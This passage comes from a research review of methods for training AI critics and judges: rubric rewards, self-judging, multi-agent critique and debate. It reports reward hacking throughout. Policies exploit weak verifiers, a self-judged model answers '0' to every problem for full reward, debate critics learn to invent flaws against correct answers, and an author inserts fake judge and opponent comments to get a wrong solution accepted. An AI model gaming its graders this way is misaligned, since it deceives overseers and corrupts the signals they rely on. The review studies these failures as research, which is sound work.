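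| Says what follows for the conclusion | 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | No: 3 | Yes: 0 |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The lenient verifier gives the knowledge critique full marks because it contains a claim, a reason and a conclusion. The strict verifier gives it 0.4 because the reason is wrong, since the model already knows every answer. Suppose the only other critique in the group is the checkability critique, which deserves 1.0 and gets it from both verifiers. With the lenient verifier, both critiques get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. With the strict one, the average reward is 0.7, which puts the checkability critique 0.3 above it and the knowledge critique 0.3 below it.

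A score of 0.4 is still too high for a worthless objection. A critic that wrote nothing would get 0.3 for avoiding false statements, so this rubric still scores the knowledge critique above an empty one. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract penalties and divide by the positive weights only, which gives the knowledge critique (2 + 2 − 3)/7, or about 0.14, and an empty critique 0. With either formula, the knowledge critique scores higher than an empty one unless the false statement has a weight of at least 4.

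The rubric also has no criterion for importance, so the sample-size critique meets every criterion and gets 1.0. No verifier can fix this. The rubric behind LMCA handles both problems better by multiplying strength by centrality.

### Rewarding answers and research plans

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, using about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. For comparison, they also trained the model on an overall mark from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the comparison model on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Adding up the rubric items with fixed weights worked less well.

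In a smaller experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which they had human-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

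A model can apparently write rubrics as well as people can if it has a good answer to work from. Conceptual questions have no such answer, but training with rubrics written without one still scored eight points higher than training with a single overall mark. The HealthBench results call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the results, so a trained model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would score higher than it deserved. The improvement was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

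Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one fixed list of general criteria for every question, but it did worse than rubrics written for each question. The four criteria in the worked example are also general. A specific rubric for the honesty proposal would include "points out that someone can check every test question", but its writer would already have to know about that flaw.

Specific criteria for judging research plans can come from published papers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues had a model read papers and write examples, each with the paper's research goal, a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. Another model chose the best example from each paper and kept 10 of its criteria. One paper was about improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. One of its criteria required the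 plan to say how to decide when to stop revising the documentation.

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. An untrained copy of the same model graded the plan using the criteria and the reference solution. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. At first the grader was too lenient. Telling it to critique the plan by listing its weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model.

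Twenty-five machine learning specialists then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three specialists per goal. Such expert evaluation is rare in this research. The specialists preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. They also judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan.

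The trained model improved unevenly, winning 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. As training went on, the grader mistakenly rated the plans as more economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as more wasteful. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

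This is good evidence that a rubric can improve a text similar to the honesty proposal, at least if training stops in time. It doesn't show that a rubric can improve a critic. A published paper shows what a good plan contained, but it rarely lists the flaws in other plans. Expert critiques would be a more natural source of criteria for a critic.

### Rewarding critiques

Li and colleagues use human critiques in this way. Their model reads two answers to a question, writes a critique comparing them and says which is better. A label records which answer was preferred. Rewarding the verdict alone would be a weak signal, because a guess is right half the time whatever the critique says. They therefore trained a second model on 12,000 examples with human critiques to list the key points that a good comparison should cover. A third model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated:

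critique score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × misstated)

A critique that covers three of five points and leaves out the other two scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of leaving it out, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. The critic earns 1 plus a multiple of this score if its verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise.

Models trained this way picked the preferred answer more reliably than those from competing methods on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks test verdicts, so they provide little evidence of whether the critiques became more valid. The formula considers only the listed key points, so it doesn't penalize invented objections or reward valid ones that are missing from the list. A single position text also lacks the preference label that the method uses to decide when a critique deserves credit.

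Kim and colleagues used one general rubric for all critiques. In one version of their training, a model rated each critique on qualities such as specificity, importance and faithfulness to the text, without considering the revision that followed. The table shows how much the texts improved when their author revised them in response to each critic.

| Critic | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
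| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| 8 billion, rewarded by the rubric for critiques | 1.90 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| 8 billion, rewarded by a joint score for critique and revision | 2.78 |

The small critic trained with the rubric reward beat an untrained critic 15 times its size, but the rubric was the weakest of the three training rewards. Kim and colleagues also found that larger untrained critics consistently got better marks for their critiques, but those critiques didn't reliably lead to better revisions. They think the author often couldn't carry out the advice. Some of the extra marks may also have gone to critiques that only sounded better. The human evaluation can't settle this because the raters compared finished texts and didn't check whether the objections were valid.

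Rubrics can also shape a critic without supplying a reward. *CriticGen* (2026) trains its critic to imitate feedback organised by a rubric.

### How policies exploit the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical or scientific questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A reference panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. In medicine, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

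Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of newly gained credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Credit counts as new if the policy has gained it since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start to end | Strong verifier, range |
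|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, the panel judged almost two thirds of the new credit to be undeserved. With the strong verifier, that share showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, support the panel's judgments. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%.

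The panel isn't ground truth, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the weak verifier scored about 75 to 76. The weak verifier failed badly once a policy trained against it, even though its score was only a few points lower. Learned judges had the same problem.

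The researchers used a model to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three types. The table shows how each type would look in critiques of the honesty proposal.

| Type of failure | Share | What it would look like in a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: part of a criterion earns full credit | 36.0% | The criterion is "names a claim and shows why it fails". The critic quotes the 95-question threshold and only calls it doubtful. |
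| Implicit as explicit: the verifier fills in what is missing | 34.6% | The critic says that researchers can check every answer. The verifier supplies the actual objection, that a model might be truthful only where someone can check. |
| Imprecise verification: a related point counts as the required one | 29.4% | The criterion is "shows that the test misses selective truthfulness". The verifier accepts the knowledge critique because it also says that a high score doesn't prove honesty. |

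The experts who rated LMCA had similar trouble with vague critiques. Imprecise verification is probably the most harmful type of error for a critic, because it can reward a false objection, while the other types mostly reward incomplete ones. The weak verifier gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. A stronger verifier of critiques would therefore probably make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

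Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

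This depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. It did so in medicine, where the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric, while the weakly verified policy scored at most 0.38 without it. A medical rubric lists many of the facts that belong in the answer. A general rubric for critiques doesn't list any flaws that the critic could copy, and a specific one would give the critic the objections it is supposed to find.

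### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a verifier that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the untrained medical model and the one trained under the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

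| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on errors and other things to avoid. Answers nearly tripled in length during training, which gave them more room to include what the rubrics listed but also to make mistakes. The share of content criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met for avoiding faults fell slightly.

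The result depends partly on the instructions. The prompt for the judges without a rubric told them to pay special attention to facts and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also say that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't train with a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

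In the worked example, 70% of the weight is on things a critique should contain. A critic could earn that 70% by adding claims, reasons and consequences until the verifier found enough of them.

### Proposed repairs

Using a stronger verifier is the fix with the clearest support. It kept the exploitation rate low and more than halved the drop in overall quality in both medicine and science. But critiques may be unusually hard to verify. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models mark reports on AI research against 931 criteria. The models disagreed on 14% to 15% of the verdicts on whether a report listed enough items or went into enough depth, but on 27.9% of the verdicts on critical analysis, the kind of judgment needed to decide whether a critique shows why a claim fails.

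Another fix is to make the verifier look for evidence before it gives credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on evidence. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Their verifier therefore gives separate marks for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest mark counts.

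This would stop a critic from earning credit for an explanation it never gave. It would help less with the knowledge critique, which does give an explanation, because a verifier that accepts the explanation won't give it a low mark for support. The deletion test should transfer well to critics, because it needs no answer key. A developer can remove the explanation from a critique and check whether the verifier still credits the critique with showing why the claim fails.

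Negative criteria address the imbalance in the rubrics. HealthBench has more of them, with 22.5% of its weight on things to avoid. On HealthBench, judges with the rubric agreed with judges without it on the better answer in 58.5% of decided cases, compared with 27.8% for the rubrics used in training. The prompts and the people who wrote the criteria also differed, so the balance of weights may not explain the higher agreement. Negative criteria are harder to write for critiques, since nobody can list every way an objection might be wrong. A catch-all criterion such as "contains a false statement" covers them all, but it works only if the verifier notices the mistake.

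Developers can also revise the rubric as the policy learns to exploit it, as Fan and Yoon do after each stage of training. For example, they might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer counts. They also raise the weights of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, was 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed verifier. This gain is for the whole method, which also gives an extra reward when another model can use the policy's answer to answer factual questions drawn from a reference answer.

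Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift. Fan and Yoon guard against this by accepting a new wording only if it keeps the original meaning and improves agreement with a separate set of reference judgements. For critiques of arguments, experts would have to provide those judgements, though revising the rubric would require far fewer judgements than training does.

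A model can learn to write the rubrics too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in turns. A rubric earns a reward if the judge, using it, picks the answer that the preference label favours. This improved results on tests of such judges by 4.7% on average. The rubric writer learns whatever criteria predict the labels. It might learn criteria about validity from pairs of critiques that experts had rated carefully, but labels from hurried readers could teach it to reward sounding convincing, even if the rubric looked respectable.

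Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, leave the criteria alone and change how they add up. They borrow a method that educational testing uses to allow for some questions being harder or more revealing than others. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an output of quality z meets it with probability:

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a and b are both 1, outputs of quality 0, 1 and 2 meet the criterion 16%, 50% and 84% of the time. If a is 3 and b is still 1, the chances are about 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%, so the verdict gives much more information about quality. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, assuming beforehand that most outputs are near average. Using this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the usual weighted sum. With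 half as many verdicts, this reward did about as well as the weighted sum with all of them.

For critiques, the method could give more influence to an informative criterion, such as "shows why the claim fails", than to one that almost every critique meets. But it assumes that all the criteria reflect a single quality, and that critiques with more of that quality are more likely to meet each criterion. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied fit this assumption poorly, because they became more complete and less accurate at the same time. If the verifier passes persuasive critiques on every criterion, the method will estimate persuasiveness.

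## Training experiments in which models judge their own arguments

Developers can also have the model under training judge its own output, without experts or a separate verifier. This is inexpensive, and the judge changes along with the policy, so the developer doesn't have to keep replacing it. But a model that makes a mistake in an argument may well miss the same mistake when it judges that argument. Two experiments come closest to training a critic this way. One rewards moral arguments that the model prefers to its other attempts, and the other rewards critiques when copies of the model rank the revised answer higher.

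### A tournament between moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment testing whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. To find moral dilemmas without an easy compromise, the researchers had a large model, Gemma-4 31B, extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model translated each one into logical statements describing the situation and two competing duties. A logic solver then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. This check doesn't establish which duty matters more, so it provides no answer key for the dilemma itself.

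They then trained a smaller model, Gemma-4 4B:

1. The policy receives a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, and writes eight arguments for a resolution.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of arguments, considers 15 aspects of argument quality and says which argument is better overall. It sees each pair in both orders, which makes 56 judgements per prompt.
3. If its preference reverses when the order does, the pair counts as a tie.
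4. A statistical model converts the wins, losses and ties into a strength score for each argument.
5. A penalty for length turns the strength into a reward:

reward = strength − 0.30 × (length − average length) / standard deviation of length

The average and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the eight arguments. An argument one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.30, but if all eight grow by 300 words, their penalties don't change. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training, although longer arguments earned no more than shorter ones for the same prompt. The comparison also would not penalize any other fault that all eight arguments share.

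De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated. Before training, the 4B model gave the same preference in both orders for about two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that people had rated higher. This agreement rate was 93.3% where people had a strong preference and 55.0% where they were almost evenly split. The larger 31B model was mainly more consistent, leaving 10.7% of pairs undecided compared with 33.5% for the 4B model, and it matched people only slightly more often, at 80.4%.

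This is a reasonable match, but the crowdworkers rated how good an argument seemed to them, and they may have been persuaded by bad ones. The pairs also came from people, and nobody rated the arguments that the policy wrote during training, where a judge's weaknesses matter most.

### More decisive, but no better at judging

The researchers compared the model before and after training on three tests. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions. ELEPHANT consists of posts by people who want advice about everyday conflicts. Its sycophancy test gives the model the same conflict from both sides, and the model fails if it agrees with the narrator both times. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

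| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice: verdict reverses when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| ELEPHANT: advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| ELEPHANT: sides with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| ELEPHANT: accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| MORABLES: picks the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but it was as sycophantic as before and slightly worse at fables. It also accepted the assumptions in a user's question more often. The models scored their own answers for framing and indirectness. When the 31B model rescored them, framing acceptance rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two sets of scores differ so much on how common the problem is that only the direction of the change is informative. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts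 learns to use the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the prompt.

The style of the arguments changed much more than the quality of the judgements. The model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. Its sentences became shorter, and it weighed one duty against the other less. The same shift appeared under all five ethical frameworks, so the model hadn't just adopted one of them.

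To find out whether the reward caused this, the researchers measured 101 features of style and compared the eight arguments written for each prompt. Arguments with more "must" and "should" earned higher rewards, and no other feature had a stronger link. Of the features that changed in every training run, half had a clear link with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction the reward favoured. The evidence is correlational, and a few features, such as bullet points, spread without being rewarded. Still, such a close match is hard to explain unless the judge's preferences shaped the style.

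A critic trained this way might learn to state its objections more firmly, which would be harmful when uncertainty is part of the objection. For example, the checkability critique of the honesty proposal rests on an uncertain probability, and a critic that left out the uncertainty would sound stronger but be less accurate.

Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the original model reversed its MoralChoice verdicts only 2.1% of the time, less often than after training. Random examples lowered the rate to 4.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts with the chosen examples and 81.4% with the random ones.

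The experiment was small, with one model size, one run of each version and dilemmas taken from four nineteenth-century Western novels. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made verdicts steadier without reducing sycophancy. The drop on fables was only 3.1 points, and the variant that trained private reasoning recovered about two thirds of it, so the evidence that judgement failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that it got worse. A larger model might do better. No run used a fixed judge, so it isn't clear whether self-judgement caused the change in style or whether any reward for good-sounding arguments would have done the same. The policy also argued for a position, which is a different task from finding what is wrong with one, as a critic must.

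### Agreement as a reward

A simpler design has the model answer a question several times and rewards each answer that matches the majority, with no judging step. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this favours whatever the model already prefers, so training tends to collapse onto the answer that was most common at the start. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model trained on science problems learned to answer "0" to every problem. Its working for one problem still contained the correct result, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward because all its other attempts also answered 0.

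*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can stand in for true answers as rewards when the mistakes in a batch don't push the model in a common direction. Applied to critics, however, the method favors common criticisms. If five of eight critiques of the honesty proposal are about the sample size, those five get the reward, and a single critique about checkability gets nothing. Training would then make the critic criticize sample size even more often.

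Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested training in which a model judges its own answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of its answers that it approved from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three models accepted, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose, from 41% to 73%.

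The effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only about 9 to 13 points when the model could reason before answering. With a Gemma policy, approval rose but accuracy did not in three of five runs. Nobody can measure the share of wrong answers for critiques of arguments, but it is unlikely to be small, given how many worthless critiques models have written for LMCA.

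Zhou also found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and check it didn't help much, since it still accepted 72%. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a proposed answer biased its judgments.

A judge of critiques could do something similar by listing the flaws in a position text before it reads any critique. This might stop it from accepting the knowledge critique, which sounds more plausible once somebody has suggested it. But deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw takes another judgement, unlike checking whether two answers to a mathematics problem match. The judge would also reject any valid objection that it hadn't thought of itself, which is the kind a critic is most useful for. Zhou leaves extending the method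 to open-ended tasks for future work.

### Rewarding critiques that a group acts on

In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, Sui and Hooi (2026) reward critiques directly. In their method, CoNL, four copies of one model discuss a problem, each with a different persona, such as a sceptic or a careful verifier.

1. Each copy writes a solution.
2. Each copy ranks the solutions without seeing the others' rankings, and writes critiques of the solutions it chooses.
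3. Each copy revises its own solution or defends it against the critiques.
4. Each copy ranks the revised solutions.

A statistical model combines the rankings into a score for each solution before and after revision. The reward for a critic is then:

critique reward = sum, over the solutions it criticised, of max(0, final score − initial score)

If a solution's score rises from 0.43 to 0.71, everyone who criticised it receives a reward of 0.28. If the score falls, they receive no reward and no penalty. The model is also rewarded for writing highly ranked solutions and for ranking solutions as the majority does. It receives no reward for the first set of rankings, because a critic could otherwise gain reward by ranking a solution low at the start and letting it rise later.

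This is the revision test, except that the group's approval replaces the unit tests. Sui and Hooi propose it for tasks without answer keys, such as creative writing and ethical decisions, but they tested it on mathematics, science and programming, where they could check the results. They trained on the benchmark problems without using the answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems.

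| Training | DeepMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| Same conversations, rewarding the majority answer | 78.8% | 70.2% |
| CoNL without the critique reward | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| CoNL | 87.1% | 73.5% |

The critique reward added about four points on DeepMath and five on AIME. Critiques led the model to correct 82.4% of wrong solutions on DeepMath and 41.2% on the harder AIME problems, but its revisions also made 3.1% and 9.4% of correct solutions wrong, respectively. So a group of copies of a model can supply a useful reward for critiques, at least when the model already solves most of the problems. Sui and Hooi say the method needs a starting model whose approval already correlates with quality. They could confirm this correlation on mathematics, but nobody could confirm it on a conceptual question.

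The reward formula also has weaknesses that matter more where there are no answers to check. Everyone who criticises a solution gets the same reward. If one copy sends the author of the honesty proposal the checkability critique, another sends the knowledge critique, and the revised proposal is rated higher, both critics are rewarded equally. Over many conversations, valid critiques may earn more reward than invalid ones, but the signal is noisy. Since there is no penalty when a revision is rated lower, a critic does best by criticising everyone.

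The scores are relative as well. The copies rank the first drafts against each other and then the revisions against each other, but never compare a revision with its own first draft. Critics can therefore earn a reward when the proposal they criticized rises from third place to second only because a rival got worse, and no critic earns anything if all four proposals improve equally.

The main protection against spurious critiques is that the author can defend the original. Sui and Hooi argue that a good defence will persuade the other copies, so the score won't rise and the critic will get no reward. That could work for the knowledge critique, as it could in a debate. But the author has the same weights as the critic and may accept the objection instead. It would then add to the plan the 200 questions that the model can't answer, and the other copies might prefer the longer plan.

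### Two critiques that the group misjudged

In two of the three example conversations in Sui and Hooi's paper, the group misjudged the critique, although the paper presents both as successes of the method. One problem asks for the largest value of x² + y² given that

log₂(2x + y) = log₄(4xy)

The equation has no solution in real numbers. Rewriting it without logarithms gives 4x² + y² = 0, which holds only when x and y are both zero, where the logarithms are undefined. The critic also derived this equation but treated it as a mistake and proposed x = 1/4 and y = 1/2, which don't satisfy the original equation. The author then changed its answer from "unbounded" to 5. The group raised the solution's score from 0.43 to 0.71, and the critic received a reward. Sui and Hooi give 5 as the correct answer.

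The other problem is to find the probability that a bug walking at random along the edges of a cube is back at its starting corner after exactly seven moves. It can only be back after an even number of moves, so the probability is 0. The author's answer was 91/729. The critic's objection was vague and contained a mistake, but it correctly suspected an error in the author's table of probabilities. From a corner two edges away from the start, two of the three edges lead closer and one leads further away, but the author had it the other way round. The author defended the table, the group kept the score about the same, and the critic earned nothing. Sui and Hooi describe this as a false alarm about a correct answer, but the author's answer was wrong.

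These examples are only illustrations, and their errors don't overturn the benchmark results, which are based on the datasets' own answers. But the errors were in mathematics, where anyone can check. In a dispute about the honesty proposal, a reader would have no comparable way to discover that the group had misjudged a critique.

Kim and colleagues avoid some of these problems because their outside judge reads the original, the critique and the revision, and checks whether the weakness the critique names is the one that improved. To check the judge, they had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, rescore 800 critiques with their revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges picked the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. This shows that the reward isn't specific to one model, but both judges could still be making the same mistake.

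### How often models are wrong together

Several recent studies have measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

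The pattern is similar on legal questions, which are closer to arguments. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on many questions, a minority was right but was outvoted. CoNL's reward for siding with the majority would train models in that minority to give up their correct answers.

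Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Using models from different companies helps only when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that this condition determined whether consensus among independently trained models worked as a verifier. CoNL's four copies don't meet it, since they share all their weights and differ only in their assigned personas.

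### What a consistency check can detect

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) work out how much of this shared error a developer can detect without an answer key. They give two models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and the developer can tell this without knowing which statement is true. If both accept only the false statement, the developer can't detect the error, because correct answers would follow the same pattern of accepting one statement and rejecting the other.

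Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check exposes those 6 errors and misses the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistics from unlabelled answers can raise the minimum number of shared errors that this check establishes, unless one makes assumptions about which statements are true. In their tests, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

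They also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Both models accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made little difference.

A developer could use the same check on a judge of critiques by asking it separately whether the knowledge critique defeats the honesty proposal and whether the proposal survives the critique. A judge that answers yes to both is unreliable. But the check won't catch a judge that always rules for the critique or always rules against it.

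The check also becomes less useful once consistency is part of the reward. In the example with 100 pairs, training could remove the 6 contradictions by teaching the models to reject either the false statements or the true ones. Both make the models equally consistent and earn the same reward, but rejecting the true statements leaves all 10 errors in place, and the check can no longer detect any of them.

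## Training experiments in which a critic argues against an author

In Sui and Hooi's conversations, a critic earned a reward when the author's revision rose in the ranking, so both benefited from the same revision. In debate training, the author and critic are opponents. The author proposes an answer, the critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. If the judge votes eight times and accepts the answer six times, the author gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

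Developers who want a better author from this game should measure how often its answers are correct, while those who want an honest critic should measure whether its objections are valid, and especially how often it gets a correct answer rejected. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind want a better author, and keep only the author's first response after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that the critic may lie.

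The reward encourages the critic to lie whenever the author is right. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a correct answer. In three, it admits that the answer is correct and earns 0. In the fourth, it invents a flaw and wins one of the judge's eight votes, which earns 0.125. That is above the average of about 0.03, so training makes the critic more likely to invent the flaw. Every vote the critic wins against a correct answer is a mistake by the judge. If the author is right 75% of the time, three quarters of the critic's practice is against correct answers, and that share grows as the author improves.

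### Mathematics problems with hidden answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that article, reports the largest of these experiments. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on another model's verdicts. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both author and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The author started slightly below that and soon passed it.

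The researchers knew the right answers but used them during debate training only to measure progress. They compared debate with two other methods, training the author on the judge's verdicts alone and training it directly on the right answers.

| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
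| Right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding the critic raised accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that requires stopping training at the right moment is risky.

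Without a critic, the author learned to write comments that posed as the judge or as an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The author assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, which gives one order for each set of earlier letters that might be left, or 128 in total. But letter 9 might already be typed, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct count is 704. The real judge accepted the author's solution, which included an imaginary opponent who couldn't find any flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic.

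When trained with a critic, the author didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The comparison rests on only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run on the right answers. The statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the small difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the author, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

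### What the critic learned

Some of the trained critic's objections were good. In one problem, the author had to minimise an expression and assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out that the author's equation has only one real solution at this value, but the problem needs three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

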